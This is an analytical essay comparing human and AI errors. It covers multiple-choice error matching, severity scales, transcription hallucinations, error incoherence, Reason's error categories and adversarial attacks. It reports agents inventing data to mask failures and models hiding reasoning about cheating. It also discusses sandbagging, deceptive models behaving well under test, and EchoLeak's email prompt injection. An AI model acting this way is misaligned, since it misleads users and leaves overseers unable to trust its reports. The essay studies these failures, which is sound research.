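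The theory predicts which wrong answer a person will give, but not how far that answer is from the right one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, concluded that a moon was visible to the naked eye when the statements only said that either the moon or an asteroid was. A model that named the asteroid instead would be just as far from the correct answer, but its error wouldn't count as humanlike.

### Choosing the same wrong answers as students

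Multiple-choice tests let researchers compare models' errors with people's. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 questions in subjects from mathematics to reading comprehension, each with four options and answers from at least 50 students. They checked how often models that answered wrongly picked the students' most common wrong answer. Picking at random among the three wrong options would match it a third of the time.

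They tested this in two ways. In the first, they gave the model all the options and had it choose a letter. In the second, they measured the probability the model assigned to the text of each option on its own.

| Model | Wrong answers (choosing a letter) | Matches students' top wrong answer (letter) | Matches students' top wrong answer (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 1,781 | 51.6% | 39.0% |
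| Qwen, 7 billion | 794 | 56.5% | 41.3% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 435 | 59.3% | 42.6% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 1,887 | 49.2% | 38.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1,259 | 51.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 747 | 54.2% | 43.7% |

Liu and colleagues stress that how often models match students changes little with size, though within each family the largest model matched students 4 to 8 percentage points more often than the smallest. The increase may come from which questions the larger models get wrong. The largest Qwen model missed only 435, and those may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong option.

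Liu and colleagues don't report how often one student's wrong answer matches the most common one, which would be a useful baseline for the models. In their example, 30% of students choose wrong option B, 20% choose C and 15% choose D, so a student who answers wrongly picks B 46% of the time (30 out of 65). On a question like this, a model that picked B in half of its errors would be at least as typical as a student.

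The same example shows why their second measure, an alignment score, needs a baseline. The score divides the popularity of the model's wrong answer by that of the most popular wrong answer, so choosing C scores 20/30, or 0.67. In the example, picking wrong options at random would score 0.72 on average, and picking them as often as students do would score 0.78. The models' average scores when they chose letters were in about the same range, between 0.73 and 0.80.

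Asking a model to play a student doesn't make its wrong answers much more realistic. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), language models simulated students of different ability answering mathematics questions. The simulations predicted quite well which questions students would find hard, but the simulated students' most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only about 31% to 47% of questions, modestly better than chance.

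More recent models differ from students more clearly on a physics test that can't have been in their training data. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave 21 unpublished questions about relative motion to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, 30 times each. The models averaged 73%, 89% and 97%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students.

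In nine cases, a model chose the same wrong option in at least 40% of its runs on a question. That option was never the students' most common wrong answer. A model's wrong answer matched the students' most common one only on questions the model rarely got wrong. Tufino and colleagues also found that each model's errors were concentrated on one option, while students' errors were more spread out. This is not very surprising, because 30 runs of one model are more like one student answering 30 times than like 30 different students.

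The clearest case is a question about a drone that flies straight across a river while a boat passes along it. About 85% of students correctly answered that the drone moves faster relative to the boat than relative to the bank. In all 30 runs, GPT-5.2 answered that one can't tell without knowing the speeds. It misread the diagram as showing the drone flying partly along the river, but applied the physics correctly to that reading.

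The reasoning behind this error is close to the target, because correcting one false premise would fix it, but few students would give the same answer. Those first results came from GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, its accuracy rose from 60% to 100% on a question about a falling pendulum, where it had got the physics wrong, but stayed near zero on the drone question.

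## How severe and how repeatable language-model errors are

Most questions that people ask a language model are not multiple choice and don't require working out a hidden rule. To find out how far off wrong answers to these questions are, researchers have judges rate how serious each one is. They also ask the same question many times to see whether the same error recurs.

### Rating how bad an answer is

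Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models. A language model had written the questions, which covered eight fields, including law, history and finance. Some were designed to provoke invented answers. Other language models scored every answer from 0 (correct) to 4 in steps of 0.5. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event 2, an answer built around a wrong central claim 3, and an invented court case 4.

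This scale measures more than distance, because its top two levels apply only to invented information that the model states confidently. Wang found that 39% of the errors in the top band (2 to 4) were fabrications, compared with none of the errors rated 1 or lower. The scale's wording makes part of that difference inevitable.

To describe how often errors are extreme, Wang borrowed an index from the study of earthquakes. If N(m) is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, then

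log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm,

where a reflects the total number of errors and b, the tail index, shows how quickly they thin out as severity rises. With an index of 1, each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer, so 100 errors of severity 2 or more would include 10 of severity 3 or more and one of severity 4. With an index of 0.5, they would include about 32 and 10. A lower index therefore means a larger share of extreme errors. Wang estimates it from the errors at or above a cutoff:

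b = 0.434 / (average severity − cutoff + 0.25).

Wang's main finding is that models with nearly equal error rates can differ in how often their errors are extreme. In the leading example, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both get 58.6% of the questions wrong, but their tail indexes are 0.655 and 1.122. DeepSeek's lower index suggests that its errors are extreme far more often.

Wang's counts don't support this. DeepSeek and Ministral each made about 43 errors of severity 3 or higher per 10,000 questions, and Ministral made more errors of severity 2.5 or higher (183 against DeepSeek's 110). The indexes differ largely because Wang's procedure picks a separate cutoff for each model. In the full results, it used all of DeepSeek's errors but only the 4% of Ministral's that scored 2.5 or higher. With a cutoff of 1.5 for both, the published counts give indexes of 0.81 and 0.80.

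A simpler measure, the count of severe errors, also shows that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are. Mistral Medium 3 and Qwen3-Next-80B both get about 59% of the questions wrong, but they made 76 and 33 errors of severity 3 or more per 10,000, respectively. Wang compared such counts directly and found that 58 of the 210 possible pairs of models had similar error rates but significantly different numbers of severe errors.

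### Severity and model size

*ERRORQUAKE*'s result on model size also depends on the cutoff. Wang reports that larger models have heavier tails. Among 14 models that use all their parameters for every word, the rank correlation between size and the index was −0.56, and −0.86 with human ratings of 11 of them. But with a cutoff of 1.5 for every model, the correlation becomes +0.84, so larger models have thinner tails.

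Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips, but a larger share of their errors are catastrophic. If so, a shared cutoff of 2.5 should reveal the heavier tail, because it keeps only serious errors. The last column below shows Wang's counts with that cutoff applied.

| Model | Error rate | Errors of severity 3 or more, per 10,000 questions | Index, separate cutoffs | Index, cutoff of 2.5 |
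|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 45.0% | 529 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60.7% | 98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 38.7% | 627 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.1% | 85 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 63.0% | 58 | 0.96 | 1.14 |

With the shared cutoff, the larger models in both families have thinner tails and make far fewer severe errors in total. However, the smallest models' scores look unreliable. The smallest Gemma model is scored as wrong on 39% of the questions and the largest on 63%, which is hard to believe. Two judges should have scored each answer, but the second often failed on small models' answers. For example, only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's 4,000 answers received both scores. The safer comparison is between the two larger Gemma models, where severe errors fell from 85 to 58 per 10,000 while the error rate stayed the same.

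Even when both judges gave a severity score, they agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.285 on a version that gives partial credit for close scores. On a version that penalises large disagreements more heavily, the model judges reached 0.37, while pairs of human experts rating a sample of 519 answers reached about 0.65. An audit of answers that the model judges had scored 2 found that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. Many of these were correct answers with too many qualifications, or with a synonym that the judge didn't accept.

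Models may also weigh kinds of error differently from people. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people's average scores for colour errors and age errors differed by 20 points. GPT-4o scored the two kinds of error almost the same.

*ERRORQUAKE* has no human baseline. People rated some of the models' answers but didn't answer the questions themselves, so the study can't show whether a person who gets 59% of them wrong would make fewer extreme errors. People would probably leave many questions blank instead of inventing an answer, such as a fictitious court case, and the scale has no obvious score for a blank.

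### Transcripts by people and by machines

Speech transcription allows a closer comparison, because people and software can transcribe the same recording. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) found that the two made substantially the same errors on telephone conversations. Both mostly dropped or added short function words. People substituted fewer words than the software and omitted more, perhaps because they preferred to leave out words they were unsure of. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) found the same overlap.

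The one large exception in both studies was that the software confused "uh" with "uh-huh". The two sound alike, but a speaker says "uh" to keep talking and "uh-huh" to let the other person continue, so a small error in sound can reverse the word's function. These confusions added only about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

Many human errors in speech transcription are judgement calls rather than clear mistakes. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites an earlier study in which 95% of the disagreements between very careful transcribers were judgement calls, for example over contractions or rapid speech.

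Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, sometimes writes sentences that nobody said, a failure that the older comparisons don't describe. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper, taken from recordings collected for research on aphasia, a language disorder. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained an entirely invented phrase or sentence. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for instance because they described violence or claimed a false authority.

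*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman was recounting her mother's death, and Whisper added a sentence about "My wife, whom I loved so much". Another transcript ended with a subtitle credit.

The usual score for transcripts, word error rate, barely rises with such inventions. If a transcript of 10,000 words has 500 wrong, missing or added words, its error rate is 5%. An invented sentence of ten words raises the rate to 5.1%, as would leaving out "the" ten times. Two transcribers could therefore have the same average error rate even if only one of them ever invents sentences.

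Recordings without speech show the problem most clearly, because the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that one version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four more recent recognisers produced text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise. A system trained to detect when the signal was uncertain produced text for 4.5%, so the failure is at least partly correctable.

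Typical transcription errors therefore look similar for people and machines, but the most extreme errors probably differ. A person who hears only room noise, for example, would presumably write nothing. The evidence for this difference is indirect, because the close comparisons with people date from 2016 and 2017 and concern other software, and the figures for Whisper don't show how often human transcribers add a sentence.

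### Twenty attempts at an expert's task

In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) directly compared the size of human and model errors. They used a 2016 competition in which teams of statisticians with doctorates each wrote one program to analyse 7,700 datasets that the teams had not seen. Each program had to estimate the effect of a treatment that people had not received at random. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects.

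Perrett and colleagues gave the competition's instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty times and ran the resulting programs. To score each program, they divided each gap between estimate and truth by the standard deviation of the outcome, then took the square root of the average squared gap. In this field, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large.

Eight of the twenty programs did about as well as the middle-ranking human entries. Four did worse, three would not run, and five failed catastrophically. Those five had errors of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations. The average error of the 17 programs that ran was about 19 billion standard deviations, although 12 of them had errors below 3. The expert entries' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.029.

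Small mistakes caused the enormous errors. Some programs weighted the data incorrectly, or gave extra weight to the observations with the most uncertain estimates, and the calculation then magnified the mistake. Some of these programs might be close to correct if distance is counted in edits, as in the work on reasoning puzzles, but their results are many orders of magnitude farther from the target than any human entry. The eight good programs all used an existing software package for the hard part, whereas the catastrophic ones implemented a method from scratch.

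The contrast is more striking because repeated runs of one model should, if anything, vary less than entries from different teams. But the conditions were unequal, because a team presumably tests a program before entering it in a competition, and a single test would have exposed the three programs that didn't run. Anyone who saw an effect of a billion standard deviations would also know that something was wrong. The experiment covers one task and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced.

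### How often the same attempt succeeds

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured repeatability across 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, using tools to answer research questions or handle airline customers' requests, and tried every task five times. A model's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three successes score 0.04.

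Consistency was low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to approach a task. High consistency is not always good, though, because a model that always fails is also perfectly consistent.

A language model also rated how seriously the agents broke the rules of the customer-service task, for example by refunding the wrong amount. The most capable models broke the rules least often. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and serious ones were rare. As in *ERRORQUAKE*, there were no human workers for comparison.

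### Bias and variance

Consistency of success doesn't show whether the failures resemble each other. *The Hot Mess of AI* addresses this by splitting a model's error into two parts. Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the target, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average:

error = bias² + variance.

Error incoherence is the share that comes from variance:

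error incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, and a model answers it four times.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 14, 12, 14 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 11, 11, 11, 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 18, 18, 18, 18 | 64 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 18, 2, 18 | 0 | 64 | 64 | 1 |

The answers in the first row average 13, which is 3 away from the target, and each answer is 1 away from that average. The other rows show that both repeated and scattered errors can be close to the target or far from it, so incoherence does not measure distance from the target.

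Real errors also vary in severity and repeatability. GPT-5.2 misread the drone diagram in all 30 runs, but correcting one premise would have fixed its answer. Whisper's hallucinations are much farther from the target, and many of them recur. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists the most common ones in a "Bag of Hallucinations" so that software can find and delete them. The programs that Codex wrote varied widely and, in five cases, were extremely far off.

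Averaging several answers can correct errors that vary between attempts, but not errors that repeat. If the correct answer is 10, averaging 2 and 18 gives exactly 10, while averaging 18 and 18 still gives 18. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, averaging several attempts by OpenAI's o4-mini at difficult science questions reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. But an agent can't average its attempts once it has deleted a file or sent a payment.

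### Longer reasoning and larger models

*The Hot Mess of AI* tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about a model's own goals and safety. For most tests, the researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. These models date from 2025, and none is near the current frontier.

In these tests, the size of an error often has little to do with how absurd the answer is. On multiple-choice questions, the main measure depends only on the probability the model gives the correct option, so a near miss and a ridiculous option count the same. In the programming tasks, the error is the share of automatic checks the model's code fails.

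On the programming measure, a model's incoherence rises only because its code fails less often. If the code passes a check in a share p of its runs, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is p. A model that passes the check 10% of the time has an incoherence of 0.1, and a better one that passes it 80% of the time has an incoherence of 0.8.

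The clearest result is that, across questions, a model's errors were more incoherent when it reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared answers to the same question. The longer half of these answers was much more incoherent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate.

Telling models to reason for longer, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence (how scattered their errors were) for every model except Sonnet 4.

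The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias and variance both fell, but bias fell faster, so the remaining error was more incoherent.

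*The Hot Mess of AI* didn't measure how people's answers vary from one attempt to the next. In its survey, separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but these rankings reflect people's impressions rather than measured errors. In the test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, GPT-4o repeated its wrong answers more than people did, so models' errors are not always more scattered than people's.

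### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM argues that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A model with a bias of one millionth and a variance of one thousandth would count as extremely incoherent because almost all of its error is variance, even though it would rarely err and could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

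One of the researchers agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The team now writes "error incoherence" and has revised its summary of the work. It still considers the model in RobertM's example the less worrying kind, because its rare failures would not all tend towards the same outcome.

A deeper disagreement is over whether the measure would detect a deceptive model. The researchers say that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show bias, because it would keep producing the same unintended outcome. RobertM replies that such a model would behave well during the test. Both can be right, because the measure covers only the errors a model makes while being tested.

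RobertM also thinks the emphasis on size is selective, because larger models were equally or less incoherent in most of the experiments. In another model family, Gemma 3, larger models were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions. The researchers reply that incoherence rises with intelligence in two of their three main comparisons, and that they claim only that larger models are not reliably more coherent. But those two comparisons come from the survey and the small imitation models, and the results for actual language models don't support a general trend in either direction.

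RobertM accepts the finding that answers vary more when models reason for longer, but this has more than one explanation. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support several. Longer answers would then vary more because of the question, whichever model answered it. A model may also reason for longer because it is unsure, which would make its answers vary too. The experiment with reasoning budgets favours explanations of this kind, because reasoning length did not have the same effect when the researchers imposed it.

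On pass-or-fail checks, a lower pass rate by itself reduces incoherence, so difficulty alone would tend to produce the opposite of this result. That is a reason not to dismiss the result as a trivial effect of harder tasks leaving more room for random slips.

The researchers originally concluded, more broadly, that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They have since conceded that parts of their summary overstated the implications, and the revised version of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the results "a piece of evidence" for that view. They defend the method by arguing that trends measured in small systems often continue in much larger ones, so they expect such measurements to predict the errors of very advanced AI better than thought experiments do.

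A single figure for incoherence can also combine failures with different causes. During a long task, an agent may lose track of a warning it read at the start. It may never look for the warning, although one search would have found it. Or it may take the warning into account and still make the wrong choice. Researchers could separate these cases by repeating the warning just before the decision, then prompting the agent to look for more information. Errors that persist after both changes would suggest a fault in the agent's priorities. Any of these failures could be intermittent or constant, and could result in a trivial mistake or a deleted database.

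## Human error categories applied to models

Psychologists have long sorted human errors by cause, because different causes need different safeguards. The best-known categories come from Donald Norman and James Reason.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

*Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. For example, someone means to throw a dirty shirt into the laundry basket but throws it into the toilet. A driver heading for the fish shop takes the usual route home and arrives without any fish. Norman examined about 1,000 incidents and traced slips to three stages: forming an intention (which may be too vague), activating the routines to carry it out (where a stronger habit may take over), and triggering each step (which may happen at the wrong moment). He left out errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems.

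Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, includes those as well. He first asks whether the actions went as planned. If they didn't, the error is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. If they did but still missed the goal, the plan was inadequate and the error is a mistake. In a rule-based mistake, the person misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one or fails to apply a good one. A knowledge-based mistake happens in a new situation for which the person has no ready rule. Reason gives medical examples:

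- **Slip:** a doctor writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5.
- **Lapse:** a nurse gives a medicine late.
- **Rule-based mistake:** a doctor uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease.
- **Knowledge-based mistake:** a junior doctor doesn't adjust the dose, unaware that kidney disease requires it.

A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without any wish to cause harm. Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* describes British railway workers who coupled wagons. The rules forbade them to stand between the wagons until both sets had stopped. But some couplings were so short that they could be connected only when the wagons hit and compressed the buffers, so workers broke the rule to get the job done, and several died each year.

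The categories of human error differ in what the person departs from. In a slip or lapse, people depart from their own plan. In a mistake, they follow the plan but miss the goal, and in a violation, they break a rule but may still achieve the goal. A model's target is usually the user's goal or a rule somebody has set, so its output can be wrong without departing from any plan of its own.

The safeguards differ too. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says training can't eliminate slips and lapses, because they happen to skilled people doing familiar work. Better design can make them rarer and easier to recover from, as Norman also argues in his later paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983). For mistakes, HSE recommends training based on good procedures. For violations, it recommends practical rules, explanations of the reasons for them, and better detection. Reason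 also emphasizes workable rules over stiffer penalties.

These safeguards rely on human errors following patterns. According to Reason, a strong habit takes over in about 40% of absent-minded slips, which supports Schneier and Sanders's view that people's errors are fairly easy to anticipate.

### One agent failure, five possible labels

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded people and AI agents doing the same 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a company's web page. They hired three qualified people for each task, 48 in all, and ran four agent setups, including ChatGPT Agent and Manus. The agents were at least 88% faster and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse. Some agents invented data to make a result look plausible. When they couldn't read a file the user had supplied, some found and used a different one.

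The agents also wrote programs for almost everything, even visual design, while people mostly worked visually on screen. About a quarter of the human activities involved AI tools, so the human baseline isn't purely human. The agents date from 2025, so the difference in quality may have changed since then.

Wang and colleagues describe the agents as masking their deficiencies, which makes the inventions sound like violations. The finished work alone can't establish that. Suppose an agent has to total 20 scanned receipts, can't read three of them, and returns a spreadsheet with plausible amounts for all 20. Each of Reason's labels could fit:

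| Label | What would have gone wrong | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The agent used sample amounts to test its program and delivered the test version by accident | Its log contains a plan to replace them, and it corrects the spreadsheet on rereading it |
| Lapse | It planned to mention the unreadable receipts, but left this out at the end of a long task | A reminder just before the last step prevents the error |
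| Rule-based mistake | It followed a rule that suits other work, such as filling gaps in survey data with estimates | It fills gaps in the same way elsewhere and openly calls the amounts estimates |
| Knowledge-based mistake | The scanning tool returned wrong amounts without a warning, and the agent had no way of handling this | An explicit error message prevents the error |
| Violation | It had an error message and an instruction to report gaps, but supplied amounts anyway | It can state both when asked, and invents less when told that someone will check |

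The spreadsheet could be identical in all five cases, and so equally far from the target, but the remedies would differ. An error message would prevent the knowledge-based mistake but not the violation, because in that case the agent already had an error message.

Researchers can ask people what they meant to do. Norman collected only slips that the person or an observer had recorded immediately, and he tried to include what the person had been thinking. The nearest equivalent for an agent is its written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Developers can make this reasoning less reliable. In one 2025 experiment, penalising models for reasoning about how to cheat on a task could lead them to hide the behaviour. A plan in the written reasoning is therefore some evidence of what the agent was doing, but the absence of one proves little. Rerunning the task with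 a reminder, an error message or an announced check is more informative, though a single rerun could differ by chance.

Wang and colleagues inferred goals from behaviour. Their software split each recording at points where the screen changed substantially, then had a language model merge related parts and name the goal of each. A separate automated check found that the named goals matched the actions in 93% of steps for people and 96% for agents. This method works well for comparing workflows, but a goal such as "complete the expense spreadsheet" would match the agent's actions under all five labels.

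### Why invented sources fit badly

People who cite a book that doesn't exist, or report a test that nobody ran, usually know they are doing it, so these inventions are mostly violations. A language model can produce a false reference the same way it produces a true one, by continuing the text with something likely, so the false reference alone isn't evidence of a deliberate choice. It isn't clearly a slip either, unless the model had a plan to cite something else. Whisper's invented sentence about a dead wife fits these categories even less well, because a speech recogniser has no plan to depart from.

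Reason's general account of error fits these cases better than his categories do. He argues that when attention, memory or knowledge falls short, people default to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. In one children's game, players answer a series of questions with "oak", "croak", "joke" and "cloak". The last question is what the white of an egg is called, and most people answer "yolk".

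An invented amount for a receipt is also a familiar kind of answer that suits its context. But entering it in the spreadsheet falsely implies that it came from the receipt, while answering "yolk" implies nothing false about where the answer came from. That false implication can do more damage than the wrong number, because it gives the user a reason not to check.

LeGris and colleagues use seven types of puzzle error, which describe only how a wrong rule differs from the right one, regardless of what the solver intended. This comparison is possible because each puzzle has a known rule. An invented source can't be compared this way because there is no single correct source, and the right response may have been to cite nothing.

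### Classifying incidents without assuming a human mind

A framework for investigating agents' failures can also do without intention. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other industries that trace an accident through a chain of causes. System factors, such as training data or the software around the model, make some failures more likely. Contextual factors, such as a vague request or a web page with hidden instructions, help to bring about a particular one. The cause closest to the incident is what they call a cognitive error, in one of four functions. Their example is a coding agent that adds payments to a website:

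- **Observation:** it overlooks existing code and plans to write a duplicate.
- **Understanding:** it doesn't recognise that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly.
- **Decision-making:** it builds its own form for card details when a safer one is available.
- **Action execution:** it leaves out the code for handling errors.

Ezell and colleagues stress that these categories describe observable flaws and don't imply humanlike mental states. The categories also group errors differently from Reason's. Decision-making errors include both forgetting a goal, which Reason would call a lapse, and giving priority to the wrong goal, which could be a mistake or a violation.

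Investigators still have to infer which function failed, because different errors can leak the same data. For example, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot known as EchoLeak allowed an attacker to extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Copilot may have failed to distinguish these instructions from the user's requests, which would be an error of understanding. Or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway, which would be an error of decision-making.

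To tell the two apart, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and details of Copilot's defences. The public reports leave out much of this. Sometimes the records may not exist, since in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both offered approved customers agreements under which they generally stored no data. The distinction matters because separating the user's requests more clearly from other text might fix the first problem but not the second.

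What looks like a model's error may also start in other software. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined 385 faults from 40 agent software projects and sorted them by component, symptom and root cause. The most common causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in software the agent depended on (21.9%). If the surrounding program discards a failed tool's error message, the agent never receives it. If the agent then invents a result, this may look like dishonesty, but the program should be fixed first.

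*Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures* (2026) explores a broader typology, for any artificial or biological agent and any kind of task. It argues that error consistency can hide details that point to different ways of processing information, and it recommends looking beyond errors to an agent's wider behaviour. In the receipt example, this includes how the agent handles the 17 readable receipts. If it copies those amounts exactly and flags a smudged digit, a general tendency to estimate becomes a less likely explanation.

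### When no agent takes responsibility

Some failures are hard to assign to any one agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

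No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445, even with no false alarms. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, which means its teams' programs missed about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, so greater capability did not consistently widen the gap.

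Each programmer could finish its own part correctly without anyone testing the whole program on patient data. When agents did notice harmful results, they more often ignored them, explained them away or treated them as another agent's responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on people in groups, and found that it accounted for much of the gap.

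This failure doesn't fit clearly into any one of Reason's categories for individual errors. The missing test could be a lapse, or the result of a mistake in how the manager divided the work. Ignoring a known danger looks more like a violation, but the programmers were also keeping to their assignments, which is often what a user wants, and an agent that makes changes outside its assignment can be dangerous too.

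The older distinction between active and latent failures fits better. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) describes active failures as having an immediate effect, while latent failures can lie dormant in a system until something triggers them. Latent failures often come from designers and managers. In the agent teams, the latent failure was an arrangement that made nobody responsible for the safety of the whole program.

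The remedies that worked support this diagnosis. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped considerably with three of the five models and less consistently with the other two. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification worked reliably across the models, while group chats and reviews of each other's work did not. The study compared the teams with a single agent, so the results don't show whether human teams would have made safer choices.

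If a single agent deliberately did weaker work than it could and didn't say so, that would resemble a violation more than an error.

### Shared labels, different causes and distances

The categories overlap even for human errors. Norman acknowledged that most slips have several causes and that he could have classified some of his examples differently. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* (2019) classified errors using Reason's categories and found that some fitted more than one. Two studies could therefore report different shares of slips and mistakes because their raters classified similar errors differently.

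Errors by a person and a model may have different causes even when they get the same label. Chacón Sartori (2025), in *Architectures of Error*, argues that errors in human code come from human cognition, while those in AI-generated code come from a process that involves chance. Srinivasan and colleagues define diffusion of responsibility by behaviour, as failing in a team to prevent a harm that the same agent would prevent alone, so the label can cover different causes. A person might hold back for fear of embarrassment, and an AI agent because its training rewarded it for keeping to its instructions. Giving one team member clear responsibility could help in both cases, so a shared label can still be useful for choosing a safeguard.

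The categories don't measure how far an error is from the intended answer. A doctor who means to write 0.5 milligrams could slip and write 5, which is off by a factor of ten, or 0.6, which is much closer. A knowledge-based mistake could produce either dose. Even if models made more mistakes and people made more slips, researchers would still have to measure each error to find out whose were farther from the intended answer.

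An error's category doesn't determine how much harm it does either, because harm depends largely on the circumstances. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales made an error that was psychologically much the same as forgetting to buy fish on the drive home. He was driving a double-decker but took a route that he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died when the bus hit a low bridge.

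## What adversarial examples add

The Welsh bus driver's habit became deadly only because the route had a low bridge. Most of the studies so far tested models in circumstances that nobody had chosen to make them fail, but an attacker can search for circumstances that do. The result is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed, often in ways people can't notice, so that a model gets it wrong. In well-known cases, image classifiers have labelled a school bus "ostrich" and an elephant "clock".

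### How an attack finds an error

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. An attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. If *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *f* the network and δ the change, the attacker looks for the δ that

maximises L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

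The limit ε keeps the change small. For the small colour photographs of a dataset called CIFAR-10, researchers usually set it to 8 on the 0–255 scale of brightness, so a pixel value of 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the standard search:

1. Start with a small random change.
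2. Calculate for each pixel value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step, such as 2, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Bring any value that has moved too far back to the limit, and repeat from step 2, for example ten times.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Suppose changing any one value by one level moves the network's score for a wrong answer up or down by 0.001. Changing every value by 8 levels, each in the direction that raises the score, adds 3,072 × 8 × 0.001 ≈ 24.6. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only √3,072 × 8 × 0.001 ≈ 0.44.

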